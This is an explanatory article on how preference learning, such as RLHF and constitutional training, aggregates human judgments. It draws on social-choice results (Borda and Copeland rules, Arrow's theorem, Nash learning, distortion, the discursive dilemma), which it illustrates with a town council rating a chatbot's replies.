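# Preference learning for groups that decide together: gathering, aggregating and training on collective judgments

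## How human judgments train a model, and what a group decision is

Preference learning uses people's judgments about an AI model's outputs to shape its behaviour. Chatbot developers use it after pretraining, in which a language model acquires its general abilities by predicting text. Nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The usual methods ask for these judgments one person at a time. Many communities, however, settle questions by discussing them and then deciding as a group, by a procedure all the members accept. Preference learning for groups that decide together concerns how such decisions could be used in training, and what a developer loses by polling the members separately.

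Suppose a developer is preparing a chatbot for a small town and asks the nine members of the town council to rate its answers. One prompt comes from a visitor who wants to film the yearly memorial procession. Answer A gives the route and starting time and asks the visitor to keep a respectful distance. Answer B declines and refers the visitor to the council office. Each member chooses privately, and six choose A while three choose B. The developer now has nine individual ratings, but the council has not made a decision. At an ordinary meeting, one member would have brought up the families who complained last year, another would have pointed out that the route is public, and the council might well have settled on a third reply, telling the visitor to film the band but ask the families before filming them.

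### From two responses to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to turn such clicks into behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI trained a language model to imitate. Then, for each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy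 towards answers that score well.

The link between a click and a number is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%; adding ten to every score changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the fitting as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, training minimizes the sum, over all comparisons, of a penalty, $-\log P$ of the choice the rater made. For the council's nine clicks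 alone, the best-fitting gap between A and B is $\log(6/3)$, about 0.69, because that gap gives A a two-thirds chance, matching its six clicks out of nine.

Training can turn a modest gap in reward scores into a strong preference for one response. The policy's training objective rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which the new policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. At $\beta = 1$, the council's gap doubles the odds of A against B. At $\beta = 5$, it multiplies them by 32, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would now choose A about 97% of the time, even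 though three of the nine council members preferred B.

RLHF works well by the measure its designers chose. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Developers still collect comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data for reinforcement learning.

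The other common approach uses a constitution, a written set of principles for training or judging a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with roughly ten such principles. In the first stage, a model answered provocative prompts, criticised each answer using a principle drawn at random, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read pairs of responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these AI comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness and fitted a reward model to both, much as in RLHF. People can read and dispute ten principles, which is impractical with tens of thousands of labels, but someone still has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues said they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought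 a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work, an idea that later experiments with collectively written constitutions took up. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long document that explains the reasons behind it. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic asked outside experts for comments while writing it but did not ask them to decide what it should say.

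### What the procedure takes for granted

Three assumptions run through all this, and the council strains each of them.

One is that people judge alone. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, for reasons of cost. The contractors shared a chat room, but its stated purpose was to let the researchers answer their questions. As is usual, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also treats the comparisons as independent draws from one distribution, so the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the likelihoods of its items. If the nine council members talk before they click, their clicks carry less separate information than nine independent ones, because each member has heard the others, yet the product counts all nine in full. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem with single raters. Pairs from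 one contractor's ranking were so closely correlated that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into the data as separate items, so they had to process each ranking as a unit.

Raters are also interchangeable. The formula includes the prompt and two responses, but not the person who chose between them. As Halpern and colleagues observe, the approach treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a common truth. A councillor whose family walks in the procession counts the same as one who moved to town last spring. That may be proper, and many councils do give each member one vote, but they have adopted that rule, whereas in training it is just built into the loss. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues themselves doubted that the average rater was the right target when raters disagreed. They suggested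 that members of a minority group might deserve more weight on text that mostly affects that group.

Finally, the procedure makes combining judgments a technical step that comes after collection. With one label per pair, the loss function combines the judgments, so there is no visible separate step. Halpern and colleagues object that this conceals a choice, because fitting one score to people who disagree amounts to applying a voting rule, whether or not anyone picked it. In a council, by contrast, members know before they speak whether they need a majority or everybody's agreement, and this affects how they argue and what they are willing to concede.

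None of this makes RLHF a mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the Bradley–Terry model is not a claim that human values are literally scalar. The assumptions do little harm when one answer is plainly better than the other. They start to cause problems when people have reasons for disagreeing, as they do on the questions a community is most likely to bring to a meeting.

### A preference, a statistic and a decision

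The phrase "human preferences" covers three things that need separate names. An individual preference belongs to one person, such as a councillor who prefers the chatbot's answer A. A statistic summarizes many people's preferences, for example that two-thirds of the council prefers A. A group decision is a judgment that a group reaches by its accepted procedure and regards as the group's.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many individual preference labels record no settled view. They draw on sixty years of survey research, starting with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings from two existing datasets of human ratings of AI outputs, the majority verdict on harmfulness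 flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A poll records this misunderstanding as disagreement, whereas a meeting would probably expose it. But if people form preferences on the spot from whatever is most salient, as this research suggests, a forceful colleague in a meeting could also sway their judgments.

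Reward learning estimates a statistic, which Halpern and colleagues define as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. The estimate can be accurate or inaccurate, depending on the sample. Nobody has agreed to the statistic, and it makes no sense to appeal against it or repeal it.

By contrast, if the council votes by majority rule and divides six to three, A is the council's answer, and the three who lost are expected to treat it as such. If the council requires everyone's agreement, the same split leaves it without an answer, and the discussion continues. If a developer merely polled nine people at their screens, the split only describes their opinions. A table of clicks looks the same in all three cases. It also has no column for the conditions (ask the families first), reasons or dissenting members' objections that a real decision often includes.

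### What the raters are there to do

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from raters, which developers rarely say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Under the extension model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. If the designers think a rater got something wrong, they have no reason to keep the rating. Under the evidence model, a rating gives designers a reason to believe something, either about a fact (this dose is safe) or about what a community thinks (people here would find this offensive). Under the authority model, who the raters are gives designers a reason to act on a rating, roughly as an arbitrator's ruling binds people who think it mistaken.

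Each role calls for a different pipeline. The table follows Coyne, who treats the two kinds of evidence separately.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' own labels; agreement between raters | A yes-or-no label usually suffices |
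| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | A yes-or-no label usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is one starting point |

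The last column follows from the purpose of collecting the ratings. When raters report on a fact, a majority of many reasonably competent people is more reliable than any one of them, at least if their errors are independent, so reducing the ratings to a single verdict does little harm. When they report on a town's opinions, reducing a 60–40 split to "yes" discards the division of opinion that the ratings were meant to measure.

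Coyne sorts published projects by these roles. InstructGPT is an example of extension, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An Anthropic project from 2022 fits the evidence model because it let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. His example of authority is "jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues in which a practitioner specifies which groups of annotators should determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportion. This is an unusual form of authority, because the practitioner picks the jury. Coyne sees constitutional training as a mixture. Designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, and the model then applies them using whatever it absorbed from human writing.

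A developer that selects raters for their agreement with the company, coaches them with worked examples and overrules them when they stray cannot also treat them as an independent authority. A group's judgment can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because of how the court chose the jurors.

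Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, two routine checks on raters' answers, measure how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If the raters are all trying to give the correct answer about, say, company policy or a medical fact, low agreement suggests that some of them are getting it wrong. But when raters are there to represent a divided population, low agreement may mean that the sample is a good one, and a developer who removes the dissenters makes it less representative. Coyne's advice leaves a practical gap, since there are careless raters in every role. The tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose could fill part of it. They check whether the same person gives the same answer when the question is repeated later or reworded, so they don't penalise anyone for disagreeing with other raters. Neither kind of test shows whether a council followed its own procedure, which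 is the main thing to check about a council's decision.

Coyne reserves authority for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and the outcome affects everyone, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. He would leave the chatbot's tone largely to its designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product speaks. He would send questions about medication doses to people who know the facts, and questions about offensive words to a sample of the community. The reply about filming the procession looks like a local case that calls for authority, but the procession's starting time does not.

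### Where a group's authority could come from

Coyne considers why anyone's rating should bind a developer. He lists the usual philosophical grounds for one person's authority over another, including consent, fairness and democratic representation, and finds that none gives a lone annotator authority just for doing the job. A group has a better claim if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to their authority. He writes that people recoil from letting one randomly chosen stranger decide for them, but find a representative group of strangers easier to accept. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature" and draws on political philosophers who defend choosing representatives by lot.

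This argument relies partly on intuition. One objection is that the developer designs the process and the annotators answer to the developer. Coyne replies that governments routinely set up independent agencies and then let them operate independently. This reply works only if the developer does the same. If a company reserves the right to discard the group's judgments, it is again only collecting evidence.

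His group is a sample of strangers whom nobody voted for, and by his own account its only claim to authority is that it is random and representative. The town council is not a random sample, but the residents may have elected it, or its members may have agreed to live by its decisions. Consent and democratic representation are both on Coyne's list, so an existing community can claim authority on grounds that his annotators lack. Its claim is narrower, though, because residents' consent might entitle the council to settle how a chatbot speaks about the town's own procession but gives it no standing over users in the next county.

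A developer can also use a borrowed claim to authority to deflect blame. Coyne warns of this "responsibility laundering", a term he adapts from Rubel, Castro and Pham. The developer advertises that experts or representatives of the public made the judgments but in practice still follows the extension model, so some of the blame for harmful outputs appears to shift to the raters. In the town, the developer might announce that the council had approved the chatbot's answers, after choosing the question, writing both candidate answers itself and dropping the ratings of members who disagreed with its staff. Coyne grants that there can be good reason to keep responsibility with the developer, so that somebody answers for the harm. A developer that wants the council's name on the chatbot's reply would have to let the council decide the reply, even if it chose an answer other than the two candidates.

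## What training does with separately collected judgments

Reward fitting has a named voting rule built into it. A group that knows which rule this is can compare its results with what the group's own procedure would have produced.

In a harder case for the town's chatbot, a visitor wants to fly a drone over the memorial procession. The mayor joins the nine councillors, and all ten privately rank three replies. Reply A explains where to launch the drone. Reply B allows flying but asks the visitor to land when the families start to walk. Reply C tells the visitor to leave the drone at home. Six people rank A over B over C. The other four rank B over C over A, because they would rather have no drone than one overhead throughout. In pairwise comparisons, A beats both B and C by six votes to four, and B beats C by ten to none.

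### Reward fitting as a Borda count

The Borda score of a reply is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Reply A has a 0.6 chance of being preferred to each of the others, so its score is 0.6. B has a 0.4 chance against A and 1 against C, which average 0.7. C has 0.4 against A and 0 against B, which average 0.2. B comes first, although six of the ten people prefer A to B.

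Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model produces the same order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. The theorem covers an ideal case with one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to each response.

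The proof is short. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, training minimizes

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer reduces the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

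$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z)$$

The right side is the expected number of wins for $y$ when it is compared once with every response, which ranks responses exactly as the Borda score does. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts. If both sums include a comparison of $y$ with itself, counted as a tie worth one half, the left side equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same function for every response. Each term of $f$ increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

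For the drone question, the equations give rewards of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, with C fixed at 0 because only differences matter. The model then predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases. The errors cancel because the fit only requires A's predicted win rates to have the correct sum. If the starting model gave the three replies equally often and training uses a tilt strength ($\beta$) of 1, the tuned model gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%.

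Some groups would be content with this. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. Reply B is everybody's first or second choice, and a meeting might well have settled on it. But if the council's standing orders require a majority vote between each pair of proposals, the council would choose A, which the reward model ranks second.

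A routine step in preparing the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority label for each comparison before fitting and discard the split as noise. The reward model then learns only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. It ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, so A comes first with two wins, B second with one and C last with none. (Because every contest now looks certain, the scores would grow without limit unless developers penalized large ones.) Two engineers with the same ten rankings could therefore give the town different chatbots without having thought about voting.

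### The replies on the list

B wins under the Borda rule only because the candidates include C, a reply that nobody ranks first. If the developer never generates C, A beats B six to four and gets the higher reward. Council members can argue about which proposals go on the agenda, but in reward training the candidates are usually whatever replies a language model happened to write.

Language models write many versions of the same thing. Suppose the list contains four near-identical versions of B, plus A and C, and people's views on drones haven't changed. Most of the comparisons for each version of B are now with other versions of B, and it wins half of those, while A's six-to-four win over B counts four times. A's Borda score stays at 0.60, B's falls from 0.70 to 0.58, and A moves into first place.

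Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard reward fit has this weakness. They required that adding a near-duplicate barely change the reward of any response. To achieve this, they weighted each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so that responses in crowded regions count for less. In a small experiment on one prompt, with language models in place of human raters, near-duplicates changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

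The repair needs a measure of distance between texts, and it assumes that people's preferences change little between texts that are close by that measure. The instructions "land before the families set off" and "land after the families set off" differ by one word, but four of the ten people care about which one the pilot is given. A measure that treats the two as copies would discount that difference, so a group has reason to want a say in what counts as the same answer.

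### Majorities that run in a circle

The Borda rule's sensitivity to C is an instance of a wider problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a rule for combining rankings might be expected to meet. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking should put that option higher. The group's order of two options should depend only on how members rank those two. The group's ranking should be transitive, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. No one member should always get their way. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all these conditions for every possible set of members' rankings.

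Borda fitting gives up the second condition, as the disappearance of C showed. Majority voting on each pair keeps it but can lose transitivity. Imagine three equal factions that rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, although each person is perfectly consistent. This is a Condorcet cycle. (Groups run into a related difficulty when they vote on logically connected questions.)

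Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF and concluded that no single voting rule is the democratic way to train a model. He proposed that developers publish the rule they use. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that developers usually leave implicit which condition they drop. Disclosure is the sensible lesson. Groups can still make decisions despite the theorem, since every working council uses a rule that breaks one of the conditions in some cases, and its members can know which rule it is.

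*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a population's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. It also shows that, with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that people's rankings are drawn at random and that every ranking has some chance of occurring, but real opinions are more ordered. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle when the options lie on a scale and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The drone replies run from permissive to strict, and both factions on the council fit that pattern. Cycles are more likely on questions that mix several concerns, or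 among thousands of wordings that differ in tone, length and content at once.

Standard training may not find the reward that matches the majority preferences, even when those preferences contain no cycle. In the drone question, a reward that ranks A above B above C would match the majorities, but the Bradley–Terry fit returned a different order.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

All ten people prefer B to C, so any fit that gives each response its own independent score will score B above C. A real reward model instead computes scores from a list of numerical features of each response, called an embedding, so changing one response's score changes many others. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that such a model can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

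Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that has only one rater. In this version, with numbers filled in, a councillor judges replies by detail and tact, and cares five times as much about tact. The first reply scores 1 on detail and 0 on tact. The second scores 0 on both. The third has slightly less detail than the second ($-0.01$) and slightly more tact ($0.01$). The councillor ranks the first reply at the top and the third just above the second. The reward fitted to this ranking is a weighted sum of the two features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. The first reply differs from the other two by a wide margin, almost all of it in detail, so the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight goes to detail. With those weights, the third reply scores about $-0.01$ and the second scores 0, which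 reverses the councillor's ranking of the two.

With several raters, the weights need no explicit limit because disagreement keeps them small. Whenever two people disagree about a pair, a large gap between its scores greatly increases the loss on one of their labels. Small weights cannot fit every comparison well, so they mostly fit those that are numerous or whose responses are far apart in the embedding. The model can still fit a pair poorly when everyone agrees on it, if its two responses lie close together.

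Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the same failure can occur with more flexible reward models. It can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, even with three raters, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more, given suitable limits on their parameters. For weighted sums, they ruled it out under idealized conditions in which the comparisons point evenly in every direction of the embedding and span equal distances, but the reward model could still violate majority preferences under those conditions. The proofs show what can happen with carefully placed responses and do not measure how often it happens.

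Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often learned rewards reverse majority preferences, using rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for small discussion groups. For each question, five people ranked four statements. On samples of 500 questions, a standard weighted-sum reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A method that penalized reversals directly, using the same features, cut these to 0.44% and 1.72%. The features could therefore accommodate nearly all of what the groups agreed on, but the standard loss gave it too little weight. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the rankings they had fitted, so how either method performs on new statements is unknown. The experiment also kept the features fixed, whereas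 large reward models adjust theirs during training.

Richer features bring their own complication. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's shortfall in predicting raters' choices into two parts. One part comes from responses that the embedding cannot tell apart, and the other, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, if the embedding merges A and C, the model has to wrongly predict an even split between them. If the embedding separates all three, the model has to fit the whole cycle. Matching each majority would take a score gap of $\log 2$ from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, about 2.08 in total, but the gaps around any closed loop must add up to zero.

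Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers. As they enlarged the embedding, the first part shrank and the agreement cost grew, and the total was often lowest at a middle size. With enough data and freely chosen scores, the best possible fit should not get worse as the embedding grows, because a richer model need not use every distinction it can make. The optimum at a middle size therefore presumably reflects limits on the fitting. Merging two responses also hides the disagreement about them without changing which one people prefer.

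### How strongly people care

Comparisons record which reply someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the six value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the four, whose relatives are walking, value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value to the group is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. Now suppose the six value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the four only slightly prefer B, valuing A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. The averages become 0.76 for A and 0.26 for B. The ten rankings can be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which reply does the group more good.

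More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with only two raters and two responses, any method's estimate of the raters' average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the method is given the exact rate at which each response wins.

Social choice theorists measure the damage with a ratio called distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could have achieved to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means people might get half the benefit they could have had. In the first drone scenario, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.70 to 0.36, or about 1.9.

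Their analysis gives each person a Bradley–Terry curve with a steepness $\eta$. When $\eta$ is low, people choose almost at random between replies they value about equally and more reliably when they care, so the win rates carry some information about intensity. When $\eta$ is high, a slight preference produces the same label as a strong one. If each person supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

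$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is 1.08, a small loss. At $\eta = 5$, someone who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one over 99% of the time. The ratio is then about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average.

Asking each person for a little more can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of opinions in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. Other results they describe use the time people take to answer as a sign of how much they care. In a meeting, the four could say that their relatives are walking, though they could also exaggerate. A council that gives each member one vote has already decided not to weigh how strongly members care, at least when it counts votes, so a high average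 value is one of several aims a group might adopt.

### Lotteries and Nash learning

Training could avoid using a single score, which cannot represent a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voting rule that selects a lottery, meaning a probability for each response. The margin between two responses is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. A maximal lottery always exists, because finding one is the same as finding the best strategy in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. For the three factions in a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

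Researchers at Google DeepMind applied this idea to language models in Nash learning from human feedback. They replace the reward model with a model that estimates how often people would prefer one response to another. Two policies then compete to produce the response people would prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. With one prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

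It does well by the distortion measure. The table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved, in simplified form for large $\eta$.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about $\eta/2$ | At least about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF | At least about $\eta$, and at most a constant times $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$; no limit at all for some ways of choosing pairs |
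| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

Nash learning therefore matches the best available guarantee, while RLHF can do far worse under the restriction that developers normally impose. These are worst-case results, and both methods may do much better on an ordinary dataset.

Nash learning does no more for a minority when one response beats every other by majority. In the drone vote, A beats both B and C, so the maximal lottery always picks A, and the four people who rank it last never see the reply that all ten place first or second. Liu and colleagues proved that, without a penalty for drifting, Nash learning mixes responses only when there is no such winner. They regard this as good news for minorities, because under their random model such winners become rare as the number of responses grows. But with thousands of possible wordings, the mixture could consist of several phrasings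 of one opinion. Halpern and colleagues also note that near-duplicates, even very close ones, can disturb a maximal lottery, although exact copies do not.

A lottery may also be unsuitable for some questions. A council can accept variety in how its chatbot describes the band, but it would find it harder to defend telling one visitor to land the drone and the next to keep flying because opinion was divided. The method also still starts from separate comparisons, so if one member had an objection that would have changed the other nine votes, no equilibrium can recover it.

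### What becomes of the other acceptable answers

After reward fitting, tuning raises the raters' odds to the power of the tilt strength, which is how the council's six-to-three split became odds of 32 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the penalties developers commonly place on drifting from the starting model correspond to tilt strengths between 10 and 100. At a strength of 10, an 80–20 split between two responses that the starting model gave equally often becomes odds of $4^{10}$, about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The same strength raises B from 51% to more than 95% on the drone question.

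Slocum and colleagues say the cause is the penalty for drifting, which both keeps the model's text close to what the starting model would write and keeps its answers varied. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, controls these two effects with separate settings. At one value, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split, apart from the influence of the starting model. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model this way, its answers became more varied with less loss of quality than when they raised the randomness of each word. The best results came at settings between standard training and full proportionality.

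Whether amplification is a fault depends on the raters' role. It helps when their disagreements are random errors, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, but it misrepresents a public that is divided. If a council has voted eight to two under majority rule, however, it expects its chatbot to follow the decision every time, and a model that departed from it in a fifth of conversations would be malfunctioning. Some developers train a separate reward for each group, but they also need to know whether a group has decided anything.

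Forcing raters to choose a favourite can also conceal agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 questions drawn from local online debates on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three language models each wrote one reply per question. For each question, three participants working separately marked every reply as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all of the replies or none. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A procedure that keeps only the top reply would have discarded the others. The replies in the third position won on just 14 questions but had majority support on 73.

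Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If each judgment had been independent, with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more replies with majority support. The observed 79% therefore mostly reflects how readily people accept a competent answer. The written reasons are better evidence that the discarded replies expressed real points of view. On whether a private company should use Malay, for instance, all three participants accepted a practical reply about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office habits. With 20 people and three judges per question, the study is too small to show how common this is in Malaysia, and Chua and colleagues do not claim that it does.

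Much depends on the question people are asked. The ten people in the town split six to four between A and B when asked for their favourite, but all ten might have named B if asked which replies they could accept. The second question is closer to the one a chair asks in a group that decides by consent, where a proposal passes unless someone raises a valid objection. But Chua and colleagues use "hidden consensus" to mean an overlap between private judgments. Their participants never met, so nobody heard a reason that might have turned an acceptance into an objection.

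## How a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments

A developer can know what every member of a group prefers without knowing what the group has decided. In the drone vote, six people ranked A (where to launch) above B (land when the families walk) above C (no drone), and four ranked B above C above A. If the ten decide by majority, they adopt A. Suppose ten people in a second town hold the same opinions, but their rules let any four members block a proposal. The four who rank A last block it, the other six settle for their second choice, and the town adopts B.

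Both towns would send the developer the same rankings. A training method that receives only those rankings must produce the same chatbot for both towns, so the chatbot will be wrong for at least one of them. More comparisons from the same people wouldn't help, because the rankings already cover every comparison they could make. The developer also needs each town's decision rule, which can be written in one line, such as "majority of those present" or "passes unless four object". The second town would also have to report who objected, because a member can rank a reply last and still let it pass.

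Standard training happens to suit the second town, because B gets the highest reward. But if the developer had never generated C, A would have had a higher reward than B, and the four would still have blocked A. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) propose using the conditions from social choice theory as an "audit vocabulary" for learned systems. An auditor could apply it to the two chatbots only if somebody had recorded how each town decides.

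Even a recorded rule can leave the outcome open. A group that decides by majority still has to choose which questions to vote on.

### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the answer

On the evening before the procession, the families hold their own ceremony, which a council of three looks after. A school pupil asks the town's chatbot to explain the ceremony for a class play. All three council members accept a standing rule that the chatbot may explain a ceremony if and only if the knowledge is public and the use is respectful. The chair thinks both conditions hold. The secretary thinks the knowledge is public, because the local paper once printed the words, but finds a play disrespectful. The treasurer has no objection to the play but thinks the knowledge is still not public, because printing it was a breach of confidence.

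| | Is the knowledge public? | Is the use respectful? | May the chatbot explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secretary | Yes | No | No |
| Treasurer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member's answers fit the rule, but the council, by majority vote on each question, concludes that both conditions are met and that the chatbot may not explain, which breaks the rule. This can happen because a different majority accepts each condition, and only the chair accepts both.

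In the 1980s, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager pointed out that a court's majority views can conflict. Most of the judges may find that a contract existed, and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most may also find the defendant not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a starker example. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every condition passes by two votes to one. If the company decides by the votes on the conditions, it will buy the guard anyway.

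How a developer asks for judgments can therefore decide the result, even when everyone's opinion is reported accurately. If the three council members compare an explanation of the ceremony with a polite refusal, two pick the refusal, and a reward model learns to refuse. If they instead vote on the statements "this knowledge is public" and "a class play is a respectful use", a majority accepts each, and a model that applies the council's rule to those statements will explain the ceremony.

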